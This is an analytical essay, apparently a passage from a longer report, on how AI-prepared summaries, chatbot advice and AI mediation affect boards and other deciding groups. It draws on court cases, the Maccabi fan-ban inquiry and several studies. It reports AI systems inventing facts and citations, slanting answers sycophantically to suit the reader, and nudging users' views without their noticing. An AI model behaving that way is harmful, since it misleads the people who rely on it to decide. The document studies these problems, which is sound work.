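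The length of the directors' papers could also hide a problem. In 2019, a lengthy board paper included a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" about Salon 95, while other documents left out critical information about the room or misinformed the directors. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports that the court did not accept references buried in the appendices of board packs as sufficient disclosure. The judgment also discusses overloaded board packs in general and places some of the responsibility on directors. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier* quotes the court's view that boards must "control the information they receive".

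Star also misled its bank. China UnionPay did not allow people to gamble with its cards, but Star's customers did so by withdrawing cash through National Australia Bank's machines on the premises. When the bank asked about this in 2019, Star sent an email that Martin had approved and that the trial judge, Michael Lee, called "badly misleading".

On 5 March 2026, Justice Lee found that Bekier had breached his duty of care on four of ASIC's seven claims, and Martin on all three claims against her (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Much of the case against them concerned what they had failed to tell the board. Bekier was responsible for taking reasonable steps to keep the board informed of serious risks, and Martin was one of the main people who held the relevant information. In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. It fined Martin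 A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). Bekier intends to appeal against the findings.

The court dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC has decided not to appeal. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, explained that the dismissal reflected the way ASIC had pleaded its case, and that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds. He wrote that, with one limited exception, all the directors had failed to pursue lines of inquiry as rigorously as people running such a risky business should.

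The case supports the view that existing duties are enough, at least for the people who prepare decisions. Bekier and Martin controlled much of the board's evidence, though they outvoted no one, and the court punished them for what they kept out of it. Even if control passes to whoever prepares the choice, in Australia that person can lose their career for misusing it. But the seven directors who depended on the withheld evidence did not get it, and the judgment came almost eight years after KPMG's reports.

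### A judge's remarks about AI

Justice Lee also wrote a few paragraphs about AI in his judgment of some 500 pages, and law firms have given them a lot of attention. He thought that boards should discuss the use of AI and adopt formal policies on it rather than just "wink at informal 'shadow' use". He said that chairs and company secretaries have a critical role in keeping the board's job separate from management's, and that ethical reasoning and judgment rest with directors, not machines.

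Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, read him as accepting that AI can help directors process and analyse the large amount of material they receive, provided they still exercise independent judgment. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) similarly advises directors that relying on an AI-generated summary does not remove their duties or their potential liability.

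That advice is sensible, but the court did not rule on whether any director was liable for using an AI summary. The events at Star took place mostly between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and none of the breaches that ASIC lists involves AI. The judge's remarks about AI are therefore *obiter dicta*, meaning they were not needed to decide the case. Later courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. Bell has endorsed the call for controlled and transparent use, but he did so in a lecture, which is not binding either.

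### When a chatbot describes the problem

A smaller Australian case did involve AI. Lanmar, an engineering and consulting firm in Canberra, had three equal shareholders, and its directors included Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes. Drebber and O'Connor thought the directors were not sharing the work evenly and wanted Landes out. They asked ChatGPT how to remove him. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that ChatGPT wrongly treated the dispute as an employment law matter and generated a framework for resolving it on that basis.

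Landes's company sued, in a case known as *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* or *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)* [2026] NSWSC 800. The court ordered the directors to sell the firm. Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* presents the case as a warning that relying on a chatbot's legal advice can lead to oppression, the legal term for treating a shareholder unfairly.

The description of Landes as an underperforming employee misled the two men. An employer can set an employee targets, issue warnings and finally dismiss him. But Landes was a fellow director, and his company owned as much of the firm as Drebber's did, so he was not theirs to manage. Once they had accepted the description, the steps that followed would have looked orderly and even fair. If the problem had been described as a falling-out between business partners, they might have negotiated a buyout or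 called in a mediator. However, removing Landes was their own aim, and a chatbot that described the dispute correctly might not have changed it.

The case fits the view that existing law is adequate. An ordinary shareholder remedy applied to people who had followed a chatbot's advice, and following it did not protect them. But the remedy came only after the partnership had collapsed, and it ended with the sale of the firm.

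In the American case *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a chief executive turned to AI after his lawyers warned him against a plan. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had bought a studio and agreed to pay a further $250 million depending on the studio's performance. When a successful new game seemed likely to trigger the payment, the chief executive asked the company's lawyers how to avoid it. They said that firing the studio's key employees for cause would not settle the matter and would expose Krafton to a lawsuit. He then consulted ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations and later deleted the chat logs. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had broken the agreement. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) reports that the chatbot sessions strengthened the evidence that the stated reasons for the firings were a pretext.

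The chatbot let him do without the lawyers who had warned him. But it probably also left the court much more to read than a private conversation with a friend would have.

### Who is the competent person?

Reliance rules assume that directors rely on a person. Bell points out that under section 189 the expert must be a person and must have given or prepared the advice. A board can ask about a lawyer's qualifications and find out what mistakes she has made. It is harder to say when a director could reasonably believe that a language model is competent, because the model may be excellent at contracts and poor at accounts, and its developer may replace it next month. Bell also asks how anyone can independently assess advice when neither the data nor the reasoning behind it is knowable.

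One reply is that there is usually a person between the AI system and the board. The deal team's leader signs the paper on the packaging purchase, and the directors can ask whether she knows how to use the system and what she checked. Bell suggests that their belief in her competence may need to extend to how she uses the system and checks its work. He leaves open whether a manager who has an AI system do the whole task has in effect delegated it to the system. The Corporations Act gives the board no power to delegate to an AI system.

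The reply doesn't work for a director who pastes the pack into a chatbot at home. Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) reports that 82% of 104 American public company directors in a recent survey had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. An Australian director who makes her own summary this way gets it from software, not from an employee or expert, so she would probably lose the presumption in section 189. She wouldn't necessarily have broken the law, because a court would still ask whether she had acted as a reasonable director would. If she had used the summary to decide which pages to read first, and then read them, her legal risk would be small.

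Section 189 also supports this view because it requires directors to assess the information, but not to know how its author thinks. If an AI system reports that a contract lets a big customer cancel, a director can check the contract. The argument is good for claims she can check against a document, but much weaker for a forecast that the customer has a 12% chance of leaving, which no document can confirm. Bell cites scholars who think reliance provisions may need amending as software produces more of the advice. On the evidence so far, the gap looks real but narrow, and a legislature could close it by specifying what directors must check before they rely on an AI system.

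### What the director never sees

The more serious difficulty is that independent thinking doesn't reveal missing evidence. The directors in *Healey* could have spotted the mistake because they knew, or should have known, about the debts. But a Star director who read the summary of KPMG's work, however independently, would still not have found the deficiencies in it. An article from the American directors' association NACD likewise argues that the only way to know whether an AI system has summarised a board pack well is to read the whole pack, which defeats the purpose of using the system.

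People who think existing duties are enough can reply that Star's summary still hinted at the problems. The words "management agreed actions" implied that KPMG had found faults, so somebody should have asked what they were and requested the reports. Lee criticised the lack of roughly this kind of inquiry. A board can also insist on receiving any outside review in full, or trace a few claims in each pack back to their source. Directors who do this will catch some omissions without reading everything.

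But a director can follow up missing evidence only if something points to it. The KPMG reports had a title, a date and a well-known author, but nothing in the packaging board's papers points to the unread supply contract. To find such gaps, a board would have to look for them deliberately, for instance by commissioning a second brief. Courts also judge directors without hindsight, as HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* notes in discussing the Star case, so a director who had no reason to suspect a gap will usually escape liability for it. That is fair to the director, but it means a board can comply fully with the law and still rely on evidence that someone else chose badly.

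The remaining reply is that the duty falls on whoever chose what the board would see, as it did on Bekier and Martin, who knew, or ought to have known, what they were keeping from it. But if an AI system skips the cancellation clause and the deal team's leader reads only the system's report, she will miss the omission just as the directors do. A court could still ask whether a reasonable person in her position would have checked a sample of the contracts, and after a few expensive failures the answer will probably be yes. Until then, the threat of a six-year ban gives an executive a stronger reason to pass on a warning he has read than to look for a clause he doesn't know exists.

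The argument also depends heavily on company law. Members of a parliamentary committee generally can't be sued for approving a report on thin evidence, and an unpaid reviewer on a grant panel is unlikely to face anything like section 180. Voters or the funding body may hold them to account in other ways, but no regulator will spend years reconstructing which papers they received.

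## The view that AI can give a group more control over its decisions

A court can punish an executive for withholding evidence from the board, but only after the board has voted. A more hopeful view is that directors could find that evidence before the vote, because software can now do most of the reading. People who hold this view can accept that whoever prepares a decision has power over it, but they think AI weakens that power because much of it comes from nobody else having time to check.

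### Reading what management has read

One person would need almost 670 hours, or about seventeen working weeks, to read the 4,000 documents behind the packaging purchase at ten minutes each. A deal team with outside lawyers can manage that, but a part-time director can't, so she has to trust the team's selection.

Economists call this gap *information asymmetry*, meaning that one side knows much more than the other. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, which Jørgensen (2026) wrote with Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum, treats it as a basic feature of how companies work. Boards have relied on executives both to carry out the strategy and to decide what directors hear about it. Jørgensen argues that AI gives directors the kind of analysis that only management used to have, so boards could spend less meeting time passing information along and more time challenging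 it.

Suppose director 6 on the packaging board is worried about the big customer. With a tool that covers the whole data room, she can ask which customers may cancel if the business changes hands, and open the contract behind the answer. She can do this without the deal team's help and without telling the chief executive that she has doubts. She may not need to search at all, because leaving the clause out of the board pack is risky if the deal team knows that any of seven directors could find it in a minute.

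The argument depends on what the tool can search. If it covers only the board pack, its answers are limited to what management put there. The data room belongs to the seller, and the deal team probably controls the company's access to it, so the chief executive might still choose which folders the directors' tool covers. Nobody would think to ask about the unread supply contract, but a director could ask what the archive contains that would matter to a buyer and isn't in the pack. The argument therefore requires AI systems that can answer such an open question reliably across thousands of documents, which is harder than finding a clause that somebody has described.

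Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, the software firm behind the Lloyds agent. Her article suggests that courts and investors may come to judge directors partly by what they could have known with the tools available, and a firm that sells such tools would benefit if directors believed this. Bell, a judge, discussed a similar idea with more reservations, so it is more than a sales pitch. Jørgensen also acknowledges that fewer people may be willing to serve on boards if AI makes every oversight easier to spot.

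### How the Habermas Machine works

Someone also has to write down what the group thinks, and on most boards that is the chair, the company secretary or an executive. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave this job to an AI system that starts from what the members themselves have written. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The experiments took place in 2023 and used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so they are an early demonstration of the method and a poor guide to what current systems can do.

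The participants worked in groups of about five. Each question took about fifteen minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, judging by that member's opinion. The system combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and the predicted vote until it has four winners.
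4. The members rank the four statements themselves, and the system returns the one that comes out on top.
5. Each member privately criticises that statement. The system drafts revised versions, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both the predicted votes and the real ones use the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that a majority prefers to every other draft wins, and a further rule covers cases where no such draft exists.

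To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 more groups and made one person in each a mediator, with training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105, but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

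Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their scores didn't change.

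Minorities kept some influence over the text. The researchers turned opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated how much each side had contributed to the statements. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticism round.

In a later trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and opinion also shifted on several other questions. To test whether the machine had swayed people, the researchers checked whether groups moved in the direction its statements leaned. They found no statistically significant link, but their estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule one out.

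Private writing may be the most useful step for a board. If most directors share a doubt but each thinks no one else has it, their written opinions will reveal it before anyone has to speak. The professor who kept quiet at the faculty meeting might have put his objection on paper. A chair could collect such notes without any AI. When the human mediator's statement won, members' views converged in much the same way, so the benefit may come from private mediation, whether a person or an AI does it.

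The procedure also has drawbacks. Members never talk to each other, which protects shy people but gives the group no chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The machine also can't check facts, so if all seven directors have read that the customer base is stable, it will repeat that claim.

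### Common ground that hides a disagreement

An average weight of 0.36 doesn't guarantee that a minority is protected in any particular decision. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the Schulze method favours majorities. If four of seven directors slightly prefer one draft to all the others, it wins even if the other three detest it. They would limit the choice to the *proportional veto core*, a concept from the economist Hervé Moulin that lets groups of members block drafts in proportion to their size.

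Members can together block a draft if the share of all the drafts that they all prefer to it is greater than one minus their share of the membership. On a board of seven with 16 drafts, three directors must all prefer more than 4/7 of the drafts, which means at least ten. A director acting alone must prefer more than 6/7, or at least 14, so she can always block the two she likes least. At least one draft always survives. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people, so their results don't show how often real committees override a minority by choosing a draft it could block under this rule.

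Other critics object to making agreement the goal at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that a designer who decides what such a system optimises is taking a position on what deliberation is for.

The packaging board could easily run into this problem. Four of the seven directors would vote against buying, two because of the price and two because of the customer. Yet all seven could endorse the sentence "The purchase makes sense if the customer stays and the price is fair", and a system that looks for the most widely acceptable statement might well produce it. The chief executive could then report that the board unanimously supports the purchase in principle. A statement of what the directors disagree about would be more useful to them. Revel and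 Pénigaud (2025) note in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that one could prompt the Habermas Machine to produce such a statement.

### Accepting a lost vote

*Losers' consent* is the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept the outcome as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen it with a system that passes each member's reasons to the others without writing a common statement.

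The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through an online research platform and asked them to vote on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of all participants, including some who had been interviewed and some who had not, explored a chart that arranged the interviewed people by their predicted support for each proposal. They could click on a person to hear a recording of that person's experience. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them, and answered questions about how far they trusted the process, understood the decision, felt heard and would comply.

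Among people who had not done the interview, the chart raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants' views on the policies hardly changed. The comparison favored the chart, because people without it saw only the result and a one-line reason.

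The chart increased trust much less among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues estimate that the interview reduced the chart's effect by 0.53, leaving an increase of only about 0.18. They suggest that the interviewed people had put more into the process and so minded more when they lost. If that is right, a board should expect the smaller effect, since its members usually put a lot into a decision.

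The researchers arranged the outcomes in advance and chose which profiles each participant saw, so that average support in the chart matched the losing result. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but felt reassured on hearing their own recording. The arrangement suited an experiment about losing, but it means the chart increased people's trust in a decision that no majority had made. A chief executive could use a similar chart to make directors feel that the board had listened to them, whether or not it had, so the experiment is better evidence about perceived legitimacy than about control.

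### The mediator also writes the text

The main objection to AI mediation is that the system that helps the members also writes the text they vote on. In each round, the Habermas Machine produces 64 drafts in four batches of 16. It eliminates 60 of them using predicted votes and shows the members the other four. Members cannot propose their own statements. Every coalition that can get a statement adopted therefore includes the machine, if coalitions are counted in the wider way used earlier for options left out of a board paper.

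Some of the machine's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original system did nothing to make its drafts cover the group's range of opinion, apart from removing exact duplicates. They also warn that its predictions could be less accurate for people who don't write standard English. The system may then discard a draft that such a member would have liked before she sees it. The researchers suggest showing members the predictions and letting them correct the wrong ones.

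A deeper problem, according to Revel and Pénigaud, is that people's preferences depend partly on how they are asked about them, so a group may have no settled will for a machine to discover. If the chair asks the directors to comment on a chance to become second in the market, they will probably write different opinions than if she asks about an £80 million bet on one customer. The machine could combine either set of opinions faithfully. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use such systems to help a group understand itself, and they warn against making the output binding or using it to justify a decision after the fact.

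The usual reply to the objection is that members remain in charge because they can rank, criticise and reject the drafts. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment with 50 groups. After writing criticisms, members preferred statements that took those criticisms into account over statements that ignored them, so the criticism did change the text in ways they wanted.

The reply works best if members write their own opinions before they read anything the system has written, and if they can add a draft or choose "none of these". It also requires everyone to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate. If two of seven directors decline, the "group statement" represents only the other five.

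AI may also fail to give a group more control if members let it do their part. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where each user has an AI agent that can write opinions and propose group statements for them, so the drafting isn't left to a single mediator. But the opinions that agents wrote from memory, without consulting the user at the time, were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. A director who asks a chatbot to write her opinion may be contributing mostly the chatbot's view.

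Ranking and criticism also do little to help with something that is missing from every draft. Directors who have never heard of the cancellation clause can spend an hour improving the wording of a statement about the customer without mentioning it. They would need to find the clause with the search tool before writing their opinions.

### What the three views disagree about

People who hold the three views define control somewhat differently, and no experiment will settle which definition is right. But they also make different predictions about what happens when a group uses AI, and evidence can show which predictions are right.

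People disagree about whether AI-prepared evidence changes what members believe. If directors read a slanted summary and still form the opinions they would have formed without it, whoever prepared it has gained very little control. Those who rely on directors' duties as a safeguard can accept that such summaries have some effect, but their position depends on directors reading sceptically enough to keep it small.

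The two views also differ over whether AI narrows the options. People worried about agenda control expect the system to offer only a few familiar choices, while more hopeful people expect it to suggest alternatives that a busy deal team would have missed. Directors' duties help less here, since they rarely cover options that nobody thought of.

Both the legal view and the hopeful one depend heavily on discussion to correct mistakes. On both views, if a summary misleads two directors, the other five will notice and say so. But those two might persuade the others, or all seven might have consulted the same chatbot.

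Finally, somebody has to be able to detect the influence, because a court can't punish an omission that nobody finds and members can't reject a draft for a slant they don't notice. A company could prepare a second brief on the same purchase without the AI system and compare the two. If such comparisons reliably reveal what the system changed, and companies will pay for them, boards can correct the problem under existing law. If not, the people who fear a hidden loss of control have a much stronger case.

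## Does AI-prepared evidence change what groups believe?

A misleading summary changes a group's decision only if members believe it and vote differently as a result. Researchers have tested AI-written summaries fairly thoroughly and have run some good experiments on individual readers, but there is much less evidence about what whole groups decide.

### Four ways a brief can mislead

Suppose the lawyers on the packaging purchase write this note after going through the data room:

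> The largest customer accounts for 30% of sales and may cancel its contract if the business changes hands. The seller's managers do not expect it to cancel. Nobody has asked the customer. In a survey, 34 of 40 smaller customers said they were satisfied.

An AI system then reduces the note to one sentence for the board pack. The system could mislead the directors by inventing, omitting or overstating facts, or by how it frames them.

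| | Sentence in the board pack | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The largest customer has confirmed that it will stay. | The customer has confirmed nothing. |
| Omission | The largest customer accounts for 30% of sales, and the seller's managers do not expect it to leave. | Every word is true, but the right to cancel has gone, and so has the fact that nobody asked. |
| Overstatement | Customers are satisfied with the business. | The survey covered 40 smaller customers, and six of them did not say they were satisfied. |
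| Framing | Of 40 smaller customers surveyed, 34 were satisfied, and the seller's managers do not expect the largest customer (30% of sales) to use its right to cancel, though nobody has asked it. | Nothing is false or missing. The reassuring facts come first, and the unanswered question comes last. |

A director would need a different check for each of these. Nobody can produce the customer's confirmation if she asks to see it. The survey does exist, and by reading it she can see that it covers less than the sentence implies. An omission may give her nothing to ask for, as with the unread supply contract. Fact-checking won't reveal a problem with framing, because the facts are right.

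These faults can overlap. "Customers are satisfied" overstates the survey by leaving out how small it was, so it could also count as an omission. But invention is the easiest to prove afterwards, and it is the fault that has led to public inquiries.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Maccabi's supporters could not attend because the city's Safety Advisory Group had decided not to admit them. This group brings together the council, the police and other bodies to advise on safety at sports grounds. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban and supplied most of the evidence for it.

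Two official accounts let us reconstruct what the group saw. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The Home Affairs Committee, made up of MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, had recordings of the group's meetings for its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

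| Date in 2025 | What reached the advisory group | What is known about AI material in it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally | Cooke found the main briefing not materially inaccurate |
| 10 October | A police commander writes to the chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale | Some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search |
| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it decides on the ban | Police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies aloud |
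| 24 October | Police present a written report, and the group meets to reconsider | The report contained an invented match and other false claims, some of them AI-generated |

Police stated in the written report that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs played no such match. Someone at the force had searched with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and one interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

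The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave MPs two other explanations before that one. In December he blamed the error on "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI, which he corrected in a letter a few days later. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. Officers had apparently used it without authorisation. The most senior person answerable for the report didn't know how part of it had been written, and he gave the public a wrong account for weeks.

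The invented match can't have caused the original decision, which the group had made eight days earlier. It could have affected the meeting on 24 October, since the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on the report. The ban stayed in place, but neither Cooke nor the MPs identify anyone in the group who relied on the match. Members could have supported the ban for several other reasons.

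The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) dates the influence differently. In August 2026 it said the 24 October briefing had "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That is hard to reconcile with a decision taken on 16 October, unless the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban. The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has made no findings yet.

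The letter of 10 October matters more than the invented match because it reached the chair six days before the decision. Police had at first planned for away fans to attend. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the "tipping point" was the police's assessment of disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax there. The committee also saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam began with a query to Copilot. Those claims could have shaped the recommendation even though officers didn't repeat them on 16 October. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

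However, the police already preferred a ban by 9 October, when the chair wrote to ask for a "slightly more clear rationale". The MPs don't say when the Copilot search took place. It may have helped to form the recommendation if an officer ran it before the force made up its mind. Otherwise, it supplied reasons for a ban the force already wanted. Both would be bad, but the AI system would have changed what the police believed only in the first case.

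People could have made most of the documented mistakes without AI. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and traces only the match to Copilot. Police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told his inspectors the number was 1,200. Police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch account, people who apparently belonged to a pro-Palestinian group threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports a view one already holds. An AI system can easily reinforce this bias, because an officer looking for evidence of danger is unlikely to question a search result that provides it.

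The police evidence also had an important omission. Police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but their evidence to the group concentrated on the danger from the visiting fans. They failed to consult local Jewish representatives, who might have disputed their account, before the decision. Removing every AI-generated sentence from the evidence would not have corrected this imbalance.

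The group's members had reason to defer to the police, who are supposed to know about public disorder. The MPs recognised this but still thought the group should have tested the evidence, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The packaging board is in a similar position with its lawyers. Once an AI-generated claim appears in a paper from a respected adviser, members judge it by the adviser's reputation and have no particular reason to suspect it.

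### Studies that nobody had written

A 2024 case from Alaska is simpler, though the evidence for it is thinner. The state's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI while preparing a resolution on mobile phones in schools. The Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) reports that the resulting state document cited academic studies that don't exist and did not disclose the use of AI. The American law firm Fisher Phillips adds in its summary that links for the studies led to unrelated subjects, including "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

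Accounts partly differ on who saw the false citations. Bishop said she had asked the system for additional sources, noticed the mistakes and corrected them before the State Board of Education met. A department spokesperson called the citations placeholders. The Alaska Beacon, the news site that questioned the department about the studies, reported that errors remained after the correction and that some of the false material reached board members.

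The board then told the department to write a policy limiting phone use during class, according to Stremple (2024), in *Alaska joins growing number of states considering crackdown on cellphones in schools*. As the headline suggests, other states were moving in the same direction, so the board might well have done this without any citations. Its draft policy the following January recommended restrictions but did not require districts to adopt them, according to Alaska Public Media's *State education board proposes statewide cellphone policy* (2025). This evidence comes from journalists and a law firm, not the board's minutes, and none of it shows that a member changed their mind because of a study that didn't exist.

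Influence can be just as hard to prove on a much larger scale. In April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind a set of American tariffs and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes the episode but calls the connection unprovable. Officials could have taken the formula from a chatbot, or reached it themselves because it is the crudest option.

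### Summaries that claim too much

AI summaries probably overstate findings more often than they invent them, though overstatement gets less attention. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the original. In a typical case, a trial reports that some patients improved, and the summary says that the treatment works.

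Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with human-written ones and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio of five means that the fault is less than five times as frequent. If people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, the odds would be one to four, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or 55% of summaries. That would still be a large difference, and the comparison with people is more informative than an error rate alone because people also exaggerate.

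Companies have since replaced most of these models. The replacements may do better, though in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. More importantly for a board, they measured the text, not how readers understood it. A scientist who reads "the treatment works" may automatically fill in the missing caveats.

Whether overstatement changes a decision also depends on what the group is deciding. A grant panel that ranks forty proposals will put them in the same order if every summary exaggerates by the same amount. It will rank them wrongly if some summaries exaggerate more than others, for instance because half the applicants wrote cautiously and the system made every applicant sound equally sure. But the packaging board is comparing one purchase with doing nothing, so any exaggeration of the competitor's prospects counts in favour of buying.

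### The same evidence for a different reader

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, tested whether language models describe evidence differently depending on who will read the answer. Guides for civil servants often advise them to give a chatbot context, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. The researchers wrote prompts like those officials might use, changed details such as the minister's name, and compared the answers.

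In one test, the prompt named a prominent German politician from either the centre-left SPD or the centre-right CDU. Switching the politician reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports", even though the prompt included repeated requests for an evidence-based answer and an instruction to acknowledge uncertainties. In other cases, a similar change did not reverse the answer, or the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular assumption. The tests were small and give no estimate of how often the problem occurs.

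The likely cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to want. It could affect the packaging company without anyone intending to mislead. The deal team's leader might reasonably tell the system that the paper is for a chief executive who wants to grow by acquisition, to help it choose the right level of detail. She might then get a different verdict on the customer as well. Directors who use their own chatbots could instead get conflicting answers from the same documents. If a cautious director and an ambitious one each ask whether the evidence favours buying, each may get the answer they hoped for and arrive at the meeting more certain than before.

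These tests also measure only the text, not its effect on readers. Alessa, Somane and colleagues examined both in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). Across several families of models, they found that summaries changed the sentiment of the original in roughly a quarter of cases, for example by making a mixed review sound positive. People who read an AI summary of a product review were more likely to say they would buy the product than people who read the review itself. Framing did affect the choice, but shoppers have little reason to check a summary before a small purchase. A director deciding about £80 million has more reason to check, and usually knows more about the business.

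### When the director is the one writing

Some influence begins before a director has read any papers. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. He gives the system unstructured ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, then repeats the process. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. A director who drafts her meeting questions this way would probably also regard it as private preparation.

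Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied a related question in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about public issues, some with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed views closer to its position than people who had written without it. Most of those who used it did not notice the bias or think they had been influenced. The suggestions also had more effect than similar arguments that people only read, so taking part in the writing seems to add to the effect.

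Warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, did not remove the effect. This counts against the view that directors' duties are enough, because those duties rely on directors knowing that a source may be slanted and allowing for it. The experiments suggest that telling directors to be careful will achieve less than one might hope, but they don't refute that view, since the participants had no legal liability and no colleagues to argue with.

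They also show more about what a biased assistant can do than about what ordinary ones do. A commercial chatbot might have no consistent lean on whether a packaging company should buy its competitor, and its suggestions would then push different directors in different directions. An assistant is more dangerous if someone has set it up to favour the purchase, or if it leans the same way for everybody.

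### What happened to scores in peer review

Academic peer review is the nearest thing to a large natural experiment on panels. At a scientific conference, several reviewers read a paper and score it separately, and a more senior academic uses their reviews to recommend whether to accept it. If AI changes the reviews, it changes the evidence that academic relies on.

In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues studied whether AI-assisted reviews affected paper scores and acceptance at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Using software that detects AI-written text, they estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of that year's reviews. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Among papers close to the acceptance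 threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

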